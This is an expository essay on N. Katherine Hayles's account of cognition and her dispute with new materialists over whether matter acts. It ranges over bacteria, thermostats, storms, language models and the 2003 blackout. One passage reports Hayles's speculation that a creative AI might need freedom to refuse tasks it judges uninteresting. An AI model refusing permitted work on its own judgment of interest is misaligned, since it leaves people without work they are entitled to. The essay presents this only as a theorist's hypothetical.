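# N. Katherine Hayles on cognizers and material agency: her dispute with new materialism

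## Hayles and the theories she argues with

N. Katherine Hayles is an American literary theorist and former chemist who argues that cognition extends well beyond conscious thought. She holds that all living organisms and many machines cognize, but that rocks, glaciers and storms do not. This distinction puts her at odds with new materialism, a family of theories from the 1990s onward that treat matter as active rather than inert, though she has considerable sympathy with its aims.

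Hayles and the new materialists disagree about what it takes to act. A storm can flatten a town, a tree can lift a pavement with its roots, and a trading algorithm can move a share price within a few milliseconds, all without needing a conscious mind. New materialists tend to say that all three act in the same sense, or at least that no sharp line divides them. Hayles groups the tree with the algorithm because both interpret information and select among possible responses. She leaves out the storm, which only has effects. This unusual division puts people, bacteria and some software in the same category.

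Hayles was a chemist before she turned to literature. Her curriculum vitae lists a chemistry degree from the Rochester Institute of Technology (1966), a job as a research chemist at Xerox, a master's in chemistry from Caltech (1969), two years of consulting for an instrument company and a co-authored paper on the electrochemistry of chromium (1970). She took a master's in English in 1970 and a doctorate in 1977. She went on to teach at UCLA and Duke, and made her name with *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), a history of how cybernetics came to treat information as something separable from bodies. She still appeals to her background in chemistry when philosophers tell her what anyone can and cannot know about objects.

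Hayles's argument with new materialism spans a decade of work and begins with two essays from spring 2014. She separated cognition from thinking in *Cognition Everywhere* (2014) and discussed Graham Harman's philosophy of objects in *Speculative Aesthetics and Object-Oriented Inquiry (OOI)* (2014). She made her argument most fully in *Unthought* (2017), which has a chapter on the new materialisms. Hayles and Sampson (2018) discuss the book in *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain*. Tony Sampson is a theorist of digital culture who starts from new materialism and from affect theory, the study of how bodies affect one another before any conscious emotion. The two agree about more than one might expect, and Sampson argues the other side capably.

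In her 2019 essay *Can Computers Create Meanings?* Hayles defended machine cognition against biosemioticians, scholars who study living processes as the making and reading of signs. She thought many of them knew biology deeply but knew little about computers. *Bacteria to AI* (2025) brings these arguments together in what she calls an integrated cognitive framework, which covers bacteria, plants, animals, humans and some forms of artificial intelligence. It includes a chapter on the contrast between rocks and microbes. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an April 2025 interview with Damiani, she described *Unthought* as the first step of the journey that led to the later book.

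### Thinking, consciousness and cognition

Hayles distinguishes cognition from thinking, whereas William James called cognition "a function of consciousness", and everyday usage mostly agrees with him. In *Nonconscious Cognitions*, the first chapter of *Unthought*, she reserves "thinking" for high-level operations such as reasoning abstractly, using language, constructing theorems and composing music. Humans may not be the only species capable of these, but they are capable of them to a greater degree than any other.

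For Hayles, consciousness includes more than thinking. She follows neuroscientists such as Antonio Damasio and Gerald Edelman in dividing it into levels. Core consciousness is an awareness of self and others, which humans share with many mammals and some sea creatures, such as octopuses. Higher consciousness adds symbolic reasoning and the autobiographical self, with its constant inner monologue. Hayles also counts as awareness the background scanning that happens just outside attention. For example, a driver absorbed in a problem turns their attention back to the road when the car in front brakes. Because information passes so easily between this scanning and conscious attention, Hayles treats both as "modes of awareness".

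Nonconscious cognition lies below all of this, in neuronal processing that introspection cannot reach. One of Hayles's examples, for which she cites the neuroscientist David Eagleman, is the way the brain synthesizes sensory input so that the world seems consistent across time and space. Eagleman gives the example of someone tapping your nose and your toe at the same moment. You feel the taps as simultaneous, although the signal from the toe has much farther to travel. The brain has to wait for the slower signal and line the two up before anything reaches awareness, and you can't observe it doing so.

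Hayles calls systems of this kind cognitive on functional grounds, because they do modelling and other work that everyone would call cognitive if a conscious being did it. The neuroscience she cites supports a good part of this, since it shows that a great deal of sorting, timing and inference goes on in the brain outside awareness. It doesn't by itself show that "cognition" is the right word for what goes on in a plant or a program. For that she needs a definition, and in *Unthought* she defines cognition as, roughly, the interpretation of information in a context that gives it meaning.

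The separation also matters for machines. Hayles thinks the common comparison between computers and conscious thought is the wrong one. Human awareness lags perception by several hundred milliseconds and can handle only a little at a time. In *Nonconscious Cognitions*, she suggests that perhaps the most important function of nonconscious processing is to keep awareness from being overwhelmed by the information entering the brain. Engineers design technical systems for much the same job. Those systems are faster than awareness and find patterns in more data than any person could read. She also finds some similarity in structure, since in both organisms and machines, simple low-level choices build up in layers into higher cognitions. But she insists that bodies and circuits work in very different ways, and she doubts the theory that the brain is a computer manipulating symbols.

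Hayles writes in the 2014 essay that "while all thinking is cognition, not all cognition is thinking". The essay has three tiers: conscious thinking, nonconscious cognition, and the material processes that give rise to both. Her dispute with new materialism is largely about the boundary between material processes and complex systems, which she conceded at once might "not always be so clear cut".

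### Four accounts of things that act

The theories Hayles argues with grew up in opposition to social constructivism, the approach by which humanities scholars had for decades explained the world largely through language, culture and power. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Corporeal and Incorporeal Machines*, a review of a book by the philosopher Levi Bryant, pairs constructivism with the much older and seemingly opposite materialism of Hobbes and Newton. Both treat matter as inert, constructivism as raw material for human thought and the older materialism as clockwork. Bryant objects that subway turnstiles, mountain ranges and ocean currents help to organize social relations and keep some people under the power of others, and that a theorist who sees things only as carriers of meaning cannot explain how.

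Bruno Latour's actor-network theory is the oldest of the four and comes from the sociology of science. Latour and his colleagues wanted to explain how a scientific fact or a machine comes to hold together without assuming beforehand that the explanation lies in nature or in society, so they traced whatever makes a difference, human or not. In one of Latour's examples, a speed bump slows drivers as surely as a police officer would, so a description of traffic that mentions only people and their rules leaves out a participant. Latour calls such a participant an "actant". Bennett (2010), in *Vibrant Matter*, quotes his definition, "any entity that modifies another entity in a trial", and adds that an observer infers an actant's competence from its performance. The rule that researchers should not decide in advance who or what can act is at least as much a rule of method as a doctrine about what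 exists.

Jane Bennett, a political theorist, adopted Latour's term "actant" for a broader, ecological purpose. Her "hunch" is that picturing matter as dead feeds human arrogance and "our earth-destroying fantasies of conquest and consumption", because it stops people from noticing what things do. Omega-3 fatty acids, for example, alter moods, and rubbish that we think we have thrown away goes on producing chemicals and methane. Bennett uses "vitality" to mean the capacity of food, commodities, storms and metals to get in the way of human plans and also to behave as "quasi agents" with tendencies of their own. This vitality belongs to matter itself, whereas the older vitalism held that a life force enters matter from outside. She doesn't deny that human subjects exist, but she sets the topic of subjectivity aside, "at least for a while and up to a point", to bring nonhuman powers into view.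 She hopes this will change politics, since energy policy, for instance, might look different if electricity counted as an actant and not just as a resource.

Elizabeth Grosz and Rosi Braidotti turned to matter because of a problem in feminist theory. Feminists had become very good at showing how language and social practice produce social categories, especially gender, but had less to say about bodies. Grosz and Braidotti found another vocabulary in the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote some of his best-known books with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Following Spinoza, Deleuze asks what a body can do, and what other bodies can do to it, before asking what kind of thing it is. Deleuze and Guattari use the word "assemblage" for a working arrangement that its parts could not manage alone, such as an orchid that resembles a female wasp and the male wasp that carries its pollen.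 Their theory starts from forces, intensities and movements, and conscious subjects are products of these.

A draft chapter posted online, *revised intro for my chapter on new materialism*, quotes Grosz as putting chaos "in the beginning". It describes new materialist ontologies generally as "relatively flat", meaning that they rank no kind of being far above the rest. Van der Tuin (2011), in *New feminist materialisms*, warns that presenting new materialism as a simple revolt against the study of language merely repeats the rhetoric of the science wars, the quarrels of the 1990s between scientists and their critics in the humanities.

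Harman's object-oriented ontology begins from the complaint that philosophers since Kant have mostly discussed the world as it appears to human beings, and have treated the relation between a person and a thing as more fundamental than the relation between one thing and another. He treats all these relations as equally fundamental. As Hayles reports the position, humans, animals, inanimate objects and even imaginary concepts exist equally, and no single viewpoint defines the others. Every object also withdraws, meaning that it has an essence nothing else ever reaches. Other things encounter only its sensual qualities, its "allure". In Harman's example, when fire burns cotton, the cotton's flammability matters but its colour and smell do not. A person looking at the cotton has no fuller access to it than the fire does, though the person misses different things.

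Harman also opposes explanations that reduce objects to their particles. Reviewers often group him with the new materialists, and he belongs with them for the purposes of this dispute, but he explicitly rejects materialism. Unlike Deleuzians, who explain what a thing is through its relations, he is more interested in what every relation leaves out.

### The aim they share

Hayles draws on the theorists she argues with. In *Unthought* she compared the arrival of new materialism, after years of theory about language, to a "burst of oxygen to a fatigued brain", a phrase that Sampson quotes back to her. A 2018 review of the book, electronic book review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, finds her making some common cause with Braidotti and Grosz. Her main tool for describing large systems also comes partly from other theorists. Hayles (2019), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*,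 credits Deleuze and Guattari, and Latour, with the idea of an assemblage as a constantly shifting collection of human and technical actors, energy flows and goods. She adds the word "cognitive" for assemblages in which information and interpretations circulate among cognizers, and the cognizers direct and use the material forces on which everything else depends.

Hayles also shares new materialists' desire to avoid "the constraints and biases of anthropocentrism" as far as possible, and she names this first when she and Sampson compare their starting points. But she and Bennett trace those biases to different sources, and much of their disagreement seems to follow from this. Bennett blames the image of matter as dead. She wants people to notice activity in matter wherever it occurs, which she thinks "the quarantines of matter and life" hinder. Hayles puts much of the blame on consciousness.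 In the 2014 essay, she argues that a self-aware mind tends to see itself as the main actor in every scene and to miss the biological, social and technical systems around it. Her remedy is to recognize cognition where there is no consciousness, in a bacterium, a plant or the software of an airport control tower. This greatly lowers the standing of human beings but does not change the status of a rock.

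Hayles also wants terms that fit both organisms and computers and that a computer scientist would recognize. She tells Sampson that one can either drop meaning and intention and speak of drives and intensities, as many new materialists do, or keep them and extend them to nonhuman organisms and computational networks. She prefers to extend them, which requires her to say how far. She and the new materialists therefore disagree about whether a less human-centred account of the world has to erase the line between cognizers and other matter. Hayles grants that the boundary between the living and the nonliving is "permeable and fluctuating", but she still wants to reserve cognition for living things and computational media. Sampson's assemblages include geology and climate alongside people and their machines, and he is willing to say that a storm changing direction over a warmer sea has made a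 decision of a kind, though not an intentional one.

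## What makes something a cognizer

Hayles counts a bacterium as a cognizer, but not a glacier, based on a one-sentence definition in *Unthought*. As quoted in electronic book review, it says that cognition is "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". She uses nearly every term in this definition in a particular way.

The definition calls cognition a "process", something a system does, so it doesn't require a brain or any special material. It also doesn't specify how big a cognizer is. A termite follows a few simple rules about scent trails, and in *Cognition Everywhere* Hayles allows that cognition may sometimes belong to a whole system rather than to any one participant.

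In her dialogue with Sampson, Hayles prefers Gregory Bateson's definition of information, a "difference that makes a difference", to the engineering sense of a quantity measured in bits. A drop in temperature is information for a tree because the tree responds to it.

Her idea of "interpretation" draws heavily on biosemiotics, which builds on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of signs. For Peirce, a sign stands for an object, and an "interpretant" connects the two. Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, uses the example of a deciduous tree in autumn. The falling temperature is the sign, and the coming winter is the absent object. The interpretant is the tree's withdrawal of sap, which makes the leaves fragile so that they drop. The tree has no idea of winter, but in the history of its species such cold has reliably come before it. In the dialogue with Sampson,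 Hayles instead describes the interpretant as the "someone" for whom a sign has meaning. Her case for plants and computers is easier to make with the 2019 version, because it requires only a response.

"Context" covers the body, surroundings and history that make a signal matter. For example, the cold that makes a maple shed its leaves doesn't do the same to a pine. Hayles borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word "umwelt" for the world as a given kind of organism can sense and deal with it. For "meaning", she quotes the biosemiotician Wendy Wheeler's remark that "meaning is always a kind of doing", and for living things the basic measure of meaning is survival.

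Interpretation depends on choice, though the word doesn't appear in the definition. Hayles uses "choice" to mean "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action", as quoted in electronic book review, and she says this doesn't imply free will. A tree chooses in this sense when it moves its leaves to catch the most sunlight, even though the behaviour is written in its genes. According to the 2019 essay, interpretation needs at least two options, because otherwise "a simple causal chain" accounts for everything that happens.

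Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Cognition requires interpretation.
2. Interpretation requires alternatives to choose among.
3. Material processes on their own have no such alternatives.
4. So material processes on their own are not cognitive.

The conclusion follows, and the first premise is true by definition. The problem is the third premise, which depends on what counts as an alternative. Hayles's example is a glacier, which cannot choose to slide into a shady valley rather than a sunny plain. Gravity and the shape of the ground determine its route. But chemistry also determines what the tree does, so pointing to physical causes isn't enough to show that the glacier has no alternatives.

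Biosemioticians often stress that interpretations can be wrong, and Hayles takes up the point. A bacterium may swim towards what seems to be food and arrive at a toxin. A glacier can crush what lies in its path, but it can't make this kind of mistake because it doesn't interpret anything.

### What changed after 2014

Choice was less prominent in Hayles's earlier account. In 2014 she listed four properties of nonconscious cognitive systems. Fitness criteria select some of their states over others, and the systems adapt in response. Their parts interact in feedback loops, which produce results that nobody could predict from the parts. Simple rules or instincts constrain what each part does. Such systems also have an "intention toward" something, which the material processes underneath them lack. A termite mound, for instance, protects the colony, though each termite only follows its trails.

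Hayles held that a technical device needed an "intention toward" to count as cognitive, but that this was not enough. People design both a hammer and a trading algorithm for a purpose, but she counted only the algorithm as cognitive. She explained the difference by the strategies that cognitive devices share with organisms, such as emergence and evolutionary selection. Her example already involved choice, though, because a trading algorithm typically has several strategies available and chooses the one with the best result.

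The 2014 criteria had an awkward consequence, as an example Hayles took from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem shows. In 1964 Lem proposed a way to model complicated systems without equations. The modeller starts with a fast stream carrying rocks of many sizes, puts in a barrier, or "sieve", that lets through only rocks of a certain size and speed, and then adds sieves for other variables until the flow matches the system being modelled. Hayles presented this as cognitive modelling without consciousness, and used the sieves to illustrate her fourth property. But a sieve doesn't interpret a rock, which either fits through or doesn't. By the 2017 definition the stream is a material process, and the cognition belongs to whoever picks the sieves and reads the result. That seems an improvement, because rivers sort gravel by size on their own and few people would call a gravel bank a cognizer.

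Hayles also changed her view of meaning. In 2014 she wrote that "for the cognitive nonconscious, however, meaning has no meaning". At the time she tied meaning to core consciousness and held that it emerges from the relation between a mind's model of itself and its models of other things. *Writing with Automated Machines* takes the remark to imply that meaning is one thing for nonconscious systems and another for human subjects, and suggests that "information" might be the better word. Hayles instead made meaning part of her definition of cognition in 2017, a year after *Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2016) set the low threshold for cognition at "using information to make choices within contexts".

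Hayles's two positions contradict each other less than they appear to, because she changed how she used the word "meaning". In 2014 she held that meaning required a conscious self, but by the time of her dialogue with Sampson it required only a response that has consequences for the system that responds. Her later claim that computers create meanings will seem much bolder than it is to readers who have the older sense in mind.

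### Jupiter's storm

One reason Hayles gave in 2014 for excluding the glacier was that anyone who knows the forces can calculate its path precisely. That reason wouldn't exclude a storm, which is hard to predict, full of feedback and emergent by most people's standards. Her 2019 essay handles storms better, using an approach she takes from the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon.

Deacon sorts physical systems by what happens to their constraints, meaning the limits on what they can do. In "homeodynamic" systems, constraints tend to disappear. Cream spreads through coffee, and a reservoir empties if its dam weakens. In "morphodynamic" systems, constraints appear and grow spontaneously. Hayles's example is the red eye of Jupiter, where storms keep circling in a consistent pattern because so much energy passes through. "Teleodynamic" systems work towards an end. They arise when self-organizing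 processes couple so tightly that each helps to maintain the constraints on the others, as in networks of chemical reactions that produce their own catalysts. A living cell does this on a larger scale, using incoming energy to maintain the structures, such as its membrane, that let it keep using energy.

Signs appear only with the teleodynamic kind. For Deacon, a constraint already points to something absent, which is whatever it rules out. If a number system allows only odd integers, for example, you notice the rule because the even ones are missing. Living things use this by treating something present as a cue to something absent that matters to them, as the tree treats cold. Jupiter's storm organizes itself, but it responds only to the pressures and temperatures acting on it. Nothing in it serves as a cue to some other condition it needs to last. A storm ends when its energy runs out,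 and it does no work to maintain the supply. This is a much stronger reason to leave storms out than the difficulty of calculating their paths, and it would apply equally to the hurricane that Sampson is willing to describe as deciding.

### A branch in a program and a fork in a river

Hayles calls the "if/else" command fundamental to the way computers make meaning (Hayles and Sampson). Such a command might turn the heating on if the temperature is below 18 degrees, and off otherwise. But a river dividing around an island can follow the same pattern, with most of the water going left if the left channel is lower, and right otherwise. In both cases, existing conditions determine the outcome. If a choice can be programmed and needs no free will, it isn't obvious why the program would count as choosing and the river wouldn't.

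Hayles accepts that a computer's logic gates are deterministic and looks for choice higher up, in programs where many logical operations meet unpredictable inputs. Programmers can add further variety by feeding a program's outputs back in as inputs, or by taking a number from the computer's clock at an arbitrary moment. But unpredictability doesn't separate cognizers from material processes, since rivers and weather also meet plenty of unpredictable inputs. Hayles also finds an implicit if/then in "Hello, World!", a beginner's exercise that displays a greeting and is about as predictable as a program can be.

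Hayles's better answer is that a cognizer anticipates the results of its actions. She takes from the philosopher John Dewey the idea that the meaning of an action lies in its consequences. The heating program turns on the heat so that the room will be warmer later, and she argues that selecting an action in this way amounts to anticipating its result. By contrast, the consequences of the river's course play no part in why the water goes left. Even if it floods a farmer's field, the river hasn't malfunctioned, whereas a program that heats an already hot room has.

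This answer works, but it changes the argument. Interpretation now requires alternatives that are better or worse for some end the system serves, which is very close to the "intention toward" of 2014. Hayles keeps intention in her later work, telling Sampson that even plants have intentions, ultimately to survive and reproduce. So the second premise should probably say that interpretation needs both alternatives and an end by which one of them could be mistaken. With that change, the tree and the bacterium still count as cognizers, but the glacier and the river do not.

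An old-fashioned thermostat is a harder test. Hayles does not use this example herself; the closest one in her 2014 essay is a smart house whose heating, lighting and entry systems share information. The thermostat contains a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, the metals shrink at different rates, so the strip bends until it closes a contact and turns on the boiler. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the dial setting and the boiler supply a context. The two alternatives are on and off, and the consequence is a warmer room. The thermostat can also make errors, since a lamp placed beside it can warm the strip and keep the boiler off while the room is cold. On a fairly literal reading, the thermostat meets every part of the 2017 definition.

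A thermostat would have failed Hayles's 2014 criteria for cognition, because it has no emergent behaviour and never adapts its own rule. Her later definition is looser in this respect. She could accept the thermostat as a very minimal cognizer, since she holds that cognition comes in degrees and that computers range from minimal cognition in simple programs to much more sophisticated cognition in networked systems with powerful sensors. Or she could insist on flexibility, adaptability and evolvability, which she calls the hallmarks of biological cognition, but that would exclude the thermostat and presumably "Hello, World!" too. The first option seems more consistent.

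This is still uncomfortable, though. If someone took the metal strip off the wall and put it in a drawer, it would bend with the temperature exactly as before, but nobody would call it a cognizer there. The difference lies in the boiler and in the people who connected the strip to it and wanted a warm room.

### Deacon's objection and the charge of biologism

Deacon denies that computers are cognitive, largely for this reason. Hayles quotes him as calling them "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves". In his view, computation passes on constraints that someone imposed from outside, whereas organisms generate their own. Wheeler agrees, adding that without a program written by a human, a computer is an inert collection of metal and plastic. Both readily find meaning in trees and bacteria, which have purposes of their own.

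Hayles calls this "biologism", meaning the wrongful extension of biological reasoning to computational media. She grants that the first living things had to organize and maintain themselves, because nothing else could do it for them. Computers arrived in a world that already had people with purposes, so design and purpose could take the place of survival and reproduction. She calls this substitution the First Great Inversion. Her Second Great Inversion is about the order in which abilities appear. Organisms had to cope with uncertain surroundings from the start and only much later acquired abstract symbols, whereas computers have symbols built in at the level of the logic gates, and engineers have to work up from there towards flexibility.

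Hayles has a point that Deacon needs a further argument to show that interpretation always requires autonomy. That wouldn't follow even if life could not have begun without autonomy.

Another of her replies is weaker. Deacon writes that a finished computation produces only a physical rearrangement of matter and energy in the device. Hayles answers that the cognitive work computers now do would arguably take the full-time labour of all 7.4 billion people on the planet, and that some of it would be beyond them however long they worked. This shows only that computers have enormous effects. Storms do too, and because Hayles herself distinguishes cognizers from material forces, she can't infer interpretation from the size of an effect.

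Her examples support her case better. One is a vision system for docking a robotic craft with a free-flying satellite. It estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a symbolic description of the scene, interprets it using stored knowledge of how such scenes change, and plans what to do, even in situations nobody foresaw. Another is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules of Go, played against itself for 70 hours, and then beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. Its programmers were hardly expressing their own Go strategies through it. The word "conduit" is fair insofar as people gave these systems their goals, but it poorly describes how the systems select what to do.

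Hayles's main disagreement with Deacon is that he requires an end to arise within the system that pursues it, while she requires only that the system work towards one. She is aware of this difference. In her dialogue with Sampson, she begins to say that computers fulfil "their purposes", then corrects this to "design mandates", because the first phrase assumes that the computer knows it has a purpose.

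She argues similarly about John Searle's Chinese room, the standard thought experiment against machine understanding. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concludes that a computer likewise matches patterns and understands nothing. Hayles instead asks what information exists anywhere in the whole system. She can decide to wake at 5 a.m. and does so within a minute or two, so something in her body must be keeping time while her conscious mind is asleep. In the same sense, a computer has information about its clock cycles, its layers of code and the next steps in its algorithms.

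Her reading of "Taroko Gorge" shows how little this requires. The program, by the poet Nick Montfort, generates endless nature poetry by slotting random words into set patterns. Hayles says that it knows its categories of words and how fast the lines should scroll. She also credits it with beliefs (that the screen will respond to its commands), desires (to fulfil its functions) and intentions, though she admits that it has no idea what the words mean. This is consistent with her definition, but it uses "belief" in a very weak sense. Searle could accept nearly all of it and still say that nobody in his Chinese room understands Chinese.

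### Rocks, microbes and language models

In her abstract, Hayles includes only "some computational media" in the integrated cognitive framework of *Bacteria to AI*. This limit is puzzling if every if/else command involves a choice, because practically all software would then qualify. In *Rethinking Cognition*, a Love & Philosophy podcast interview about the book, she says that some other organisms sense or survive better than humans do.

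Bacteria are one of Hayles's best examples. *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, describes her use of CRISPR, the gene-editing method that scientists adapted from bacterial immunity. A bacterium copies some of an attacking virus's DNA into its own, and later uses the copy to attack the virus. A bacterium fits the definition much better than a thermostat does, because the copy stands for a virus that isn't there and the bacterium's survival depends on the copy matching the virus. Hayles therefore treats gene editing as joint work by human and bacterial cognition.

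In the chapter on rocks and microbes, Hayles contrasts the "two different temporal regimes" of biological and mineral evolution. Mineral evolution is a serious idea in geology. Gillen (2016) explains in *Notes on Mineral Evolution* that, on this view, the Earth's minerals formed in sequence and have interacted with living things for billions of years. This doesn't undermine Hayles's 2014 criteria, which began with evolutionary dynamics, because mineral evolution, as Gillen notes, relies on non-Darwinian principles. Crystals don't leave offspring that inherit their successful responses, so the formation of new minerals in sequence is no reason to think that any of them interprets anything.

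Language models are a more difficult case. The book discusses GPT-3 and GPT-4, and although BSLS finds some of the GPT-3 material "slightly dated", the basic question also applies to their successors. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, given what has come before, and one of them is added to the text. It is therefore easy to identify alternatives and context, but harder to identify meaning. Hayles again asks what the computer's umwelt is, and in the Love & Philosophy interview she speaks of a *conceptual* umwelt for AI. Her interviewer, the philosopher Andrea Hiott, finds this profound because language is where such an umwelt could overlap with ours. Hiott is less happy when Hayles talks about AI as having a body.

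In her chapter on GPT-4, Hayles also considers what it would take for an AI to be creative on its own terms. It might be interested in problems in data compression, for example, and it would need the freedom to refuse a task "based on its own judgment of whether the problem is interesting or not". Such a system would partly meet Deacon's objection, since at least some of its ends would be its own. Hayles's definition requires less than this, and "Taroko Gorge" would already meet it.

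## Whether matter acts: Latour, Bennett and Deleuzian new materialism

Hayles readily grants that glaciers have agency if agency just means having effects, since a glacier carves valleys and crushes whatever is in its way. She denies that it chooses its route. In *Unthought* she uses different words to mark this difference. According to *Synaptic Chips, Non-Cognizers, and Wild Minds*, Angerer's German review of the book, she calls cognizers "actors" and noncognizers "agents". Pilotti, another reviewer, also describes cognizers as "autonomous actors". Many philosophers would find Hayles's usage backwards, because they reserve "agent" for someone who acts on purpose. Her use of the word is closer to a chemist's when calling bleach an oxidizing agent.

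Hayles doesn't keep to this vocabulary everywhere. When she credits a poetry program with beliefs, desires and intentions, she says philosophers usually require these for agency, and a glacier has none of them. So the dispute over whether matter has agency is partly about what "agency" means and partly about whether the effects of matter and the decisions of cognizers need different kinds of explanation.

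Hayles tells Sampson that the behaviour of nonliving things is the "resultant of all the forces involved", and can be explained without mentioning choice or interpretation (Hayles and Sampson). Materials scientists and stress engineers work this way, and can successfully simulate even some phenomena that are too variable to predict accurately. A purely physical account of a bacterium swimming into a toxin leaves out the fact that the bacterium has made a mistake, even if a biochemist might say that forces and molecules explain the bacterium too. A physical account of a falling rock doesn't seem to leave out anything of the kind.

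Angerer reports that Hayles intends a continuous and pervasive interpenetration that runs "through, within, and beyond" cognizers and noncognizers, rather than a binary arrangement. A person, for example, is a cognizer, but the person's bones and blood are still material processes.

### What Hayles keeps from Latour

Latour counts anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor. Bennett quotes another of his definitions, in which an actant is "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others" and needs no special motivation. In Bennett's summary of Latour's book on Aramis, an experimental transit system for Paris, the cars, magnets and electricity contributed to events alongside people, words and regulations, rather than only limiting what the people could do. Latour also denies that anyone fully controls an action. "I never act; I am always slightly surprised by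 what I do," he writes, and he extends this surprise to nonhuman things.

Hayles accepts a good deal of this. In an interview (Pötzsch and Hayles, 2014), she calls it "a good corrective" to see agency as distributed among human and nonhuman entities, and says that the supremacy of human agency appears to be an illusion. In her essay on electronic literature, she asks readers to imagine sitting in a conference room in Dubai with a coffee and a tablet, feeling like independent people. The city stands on sand, and nobody could sit there comfortably without water purification, power lines, traffic control and sewage plants. The feeling of independence is a by-product of this equipment, which people can forget about "at least until the next blackout or breakdown".

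She then adds that cognizers "direct, use, and interpret" the material forces on which an assemblage depends, and that their decisions make it flexible and adaptable. Latour's test doesn't capture this difference. In the 2019 version of the essay, Hayles imagines every computer failing overnight. Cars, trains and planes stop at once, the electrical grid and water plants soon begin to fail, and perhaps most people now alive die. Computers are certainly actants by Latour's test, but so is water, and Dubai would empty even faster without it. Unlike the water, the computers adjust the supply to keep the city going when conditions change. Hayles's point therefore rests on control, because people depend just as heavily on many things that control nothing.

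Latour can reasonably reply that researchers who decide beforehand that cognizers direct and materials get directed may miss cases in which the materials frustrated everyone's plans. But Hayles's categories need not have this result. They specify what kind of thing a participant can do and leave open how much it mattered on a particular occasion, so they allow for cases such as a flood, on which the cognizers present may have no influence.

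Hayles prefers "assemblage" to Latour's "network", although she uses the second word to define the first. In 2018 she described an assemblage as a "flexible and constantly shifting network". A year later she changed "network" to "collectivity", but still called a cognitive assemblage "a particular kind of network". She probably prefers "assemblage" because "network" suggests fixed points joined by lines, whereas she wants to include energy, goods and participants that come and go. She also warns in *Nonconscious Cognitions* that an assemblage is not an "amorphous blob", because sensors, actuators and cognitive processes give its interactions a precise structure. In the abstract of her 2016 article, cognition connects the parts (Hayles), whereas for Latour two things are connected if one affects the other.

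### Bennett's blackout

Bennett uses "thing-power" for the ability of inanimate things "to animate, to act, to produce effects dramatic and subtle". She describes noticing it one June morning in Baltimore in a work glove, some oak pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick that had collected on a storm drain. The rat repelled her and the litter dismayed her, but the objects also struck her as more than things that people had used and dropped. She herself raises the objection that this power may have come from her own memories and associations. "It could be," she answers, but perhaps the activity in her head was also an instance of vital matter. Hayles could agree that thinking is a material process, but it wouldn't follow that the bottle cap was doing anything.

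Bennett has a stronger example from her jury service. The prosecution presented a small vial with microscopic traces from the defendant's hand, which showed that the hand had fired a gun or been within three feet of one. The vial became vital to the verdict, so it made a difference in Latour's sense, but it did so because expert witnesses could read the traces and explain them to a jury.

Bennett's best example is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. Several generators in Ohio and Michigan disconnected from the grid for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of power through the transmission lines. A brush fire burnt one line and others touched trees. As each line failed, the others had to carry more power and overloaded in turn. Within one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie disconnected. The blackout eventually affected 50 million people and shut down more than a hundred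 power plants, including 22 nuclear reactors.

Bennett pays close attention to reactive power, a property of the electricity itself. In an alternating-current grid, current and voltage rise and fall in waves. When the waves are in step, they deliver active power, which runs lamps and hair dryers. The motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also need reactive power, in which the waves are out of step. Reactive power doesn't turn the motor, but it keeps up the voltage that the whole system needs. It fades over distance, so plants have to produce it near the people who use it.

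In 1992 Congress allowed companies to buy power in one part of the country and sell it in another. The new long-distance trade put more load on the lines, and heavily loaded lines consume more reactive power. Plants could have made more reactive power, but then they would have had less power to sell. The resulting shortage of reactive power was one of the causes of the blackout.

Bennett's list of participants includes coal, sweat, computer programs, electron streams, profit motives, legislation, economic theory, wire and wood. She also describes electricity as making choices, writing that sometimes "it chooses its path on the spot". In one shipment of power from the Pacific Northwest to Utah, for instance, 33% flowed through Southern California and 30% through Arizona. During the blackout, power that had been flowing along the southern shore of Lake Erie reversed direction and ran in a huge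 loop through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan.

Electric current doesn't choose its path in Hayles's sense. It divides among the available routes according to how strongly each one impedes it. The result surprises people who expect power to follow the route in a sales contract, but no route is a mistake for the electricity, because it has no point of view. The same answer applies to the philosopher Manuel De Landa, whom Bennett quotes as saying that inorganic matter has "a wider range of alternatives" for creating structure than simple changes of phase. He may well be right, but having several possible outcomes isn't enough for interpretation unless one of them can be wrong.

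Bennett has a deeper reason for resisting this. She follows Spinoza, who held that every body strives to persist, so that even a falling stone is "endeavoring" to continue its motion. If that were literally true, stones would have ends too, and Hayles would have no good reason to leave them out. But Bennett describes the striving of simple bodies as "a stubbornness or inertial tendency to persist". A complex body, by contrast, must continually invent ways to make up for disturbances in order to keep its parts in a certain relation to one another. Only this second kind of striving looks much like having an end, since a stone that comes to rest hasn't failed at anything. So Bennett's account contains a distinction rather like the one Hayles wants, though she treats it as a difference of degree.

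One can sort the participants in the blackout into Hayles's cognizers and noncognizers. The grid operators, energy traders, legislators, customers and control programs are cognizers. The devices that disconnect a generator when the voltage falls too low are probably minimal cognizers, for the same reasons as a thermostat. Coal, wire, fire and electricity, including reactive power, are noncognizers. Trees are harder to classify, because a tree chooses in Hayles's sense when it grows towards the light, but once its branch touches a power line, only its conductivity matters. Legislation and economic theory don't fit either category very well, because cognizers make and interpret them.

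Bennett's flat list has the advantage of making reactive power hard to overlook. Anyone who started from the cognizers would look first at control rooms, companies and regulators, and might think of electricity as a product that goes wherever the seller sends it. The advocates of the 1992 law seem to have made a similar mistake when they created a continent-wide market without anticipating its effect on the supply of reactive power.

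The sorted list has the advantage of separating a line that burns from a generator that disconnects. The line failed, whereas the generator's protective equipment responded to a sign of danger, and may have protected that plant well while making things worse for everyone else. Engineers can change the settings that produce such a response. The flat list also puts "computer programs" between electromagnetic fields and electron streams, as if they contributed in much the same way. Yet the official investigation found that alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped working that afternoon without the operators realizing it, so their screens gave them no warning as lines went out of service. The missing warning was a failure of information, which is hard to describe without saying who needed the warning and what they would have done with it.

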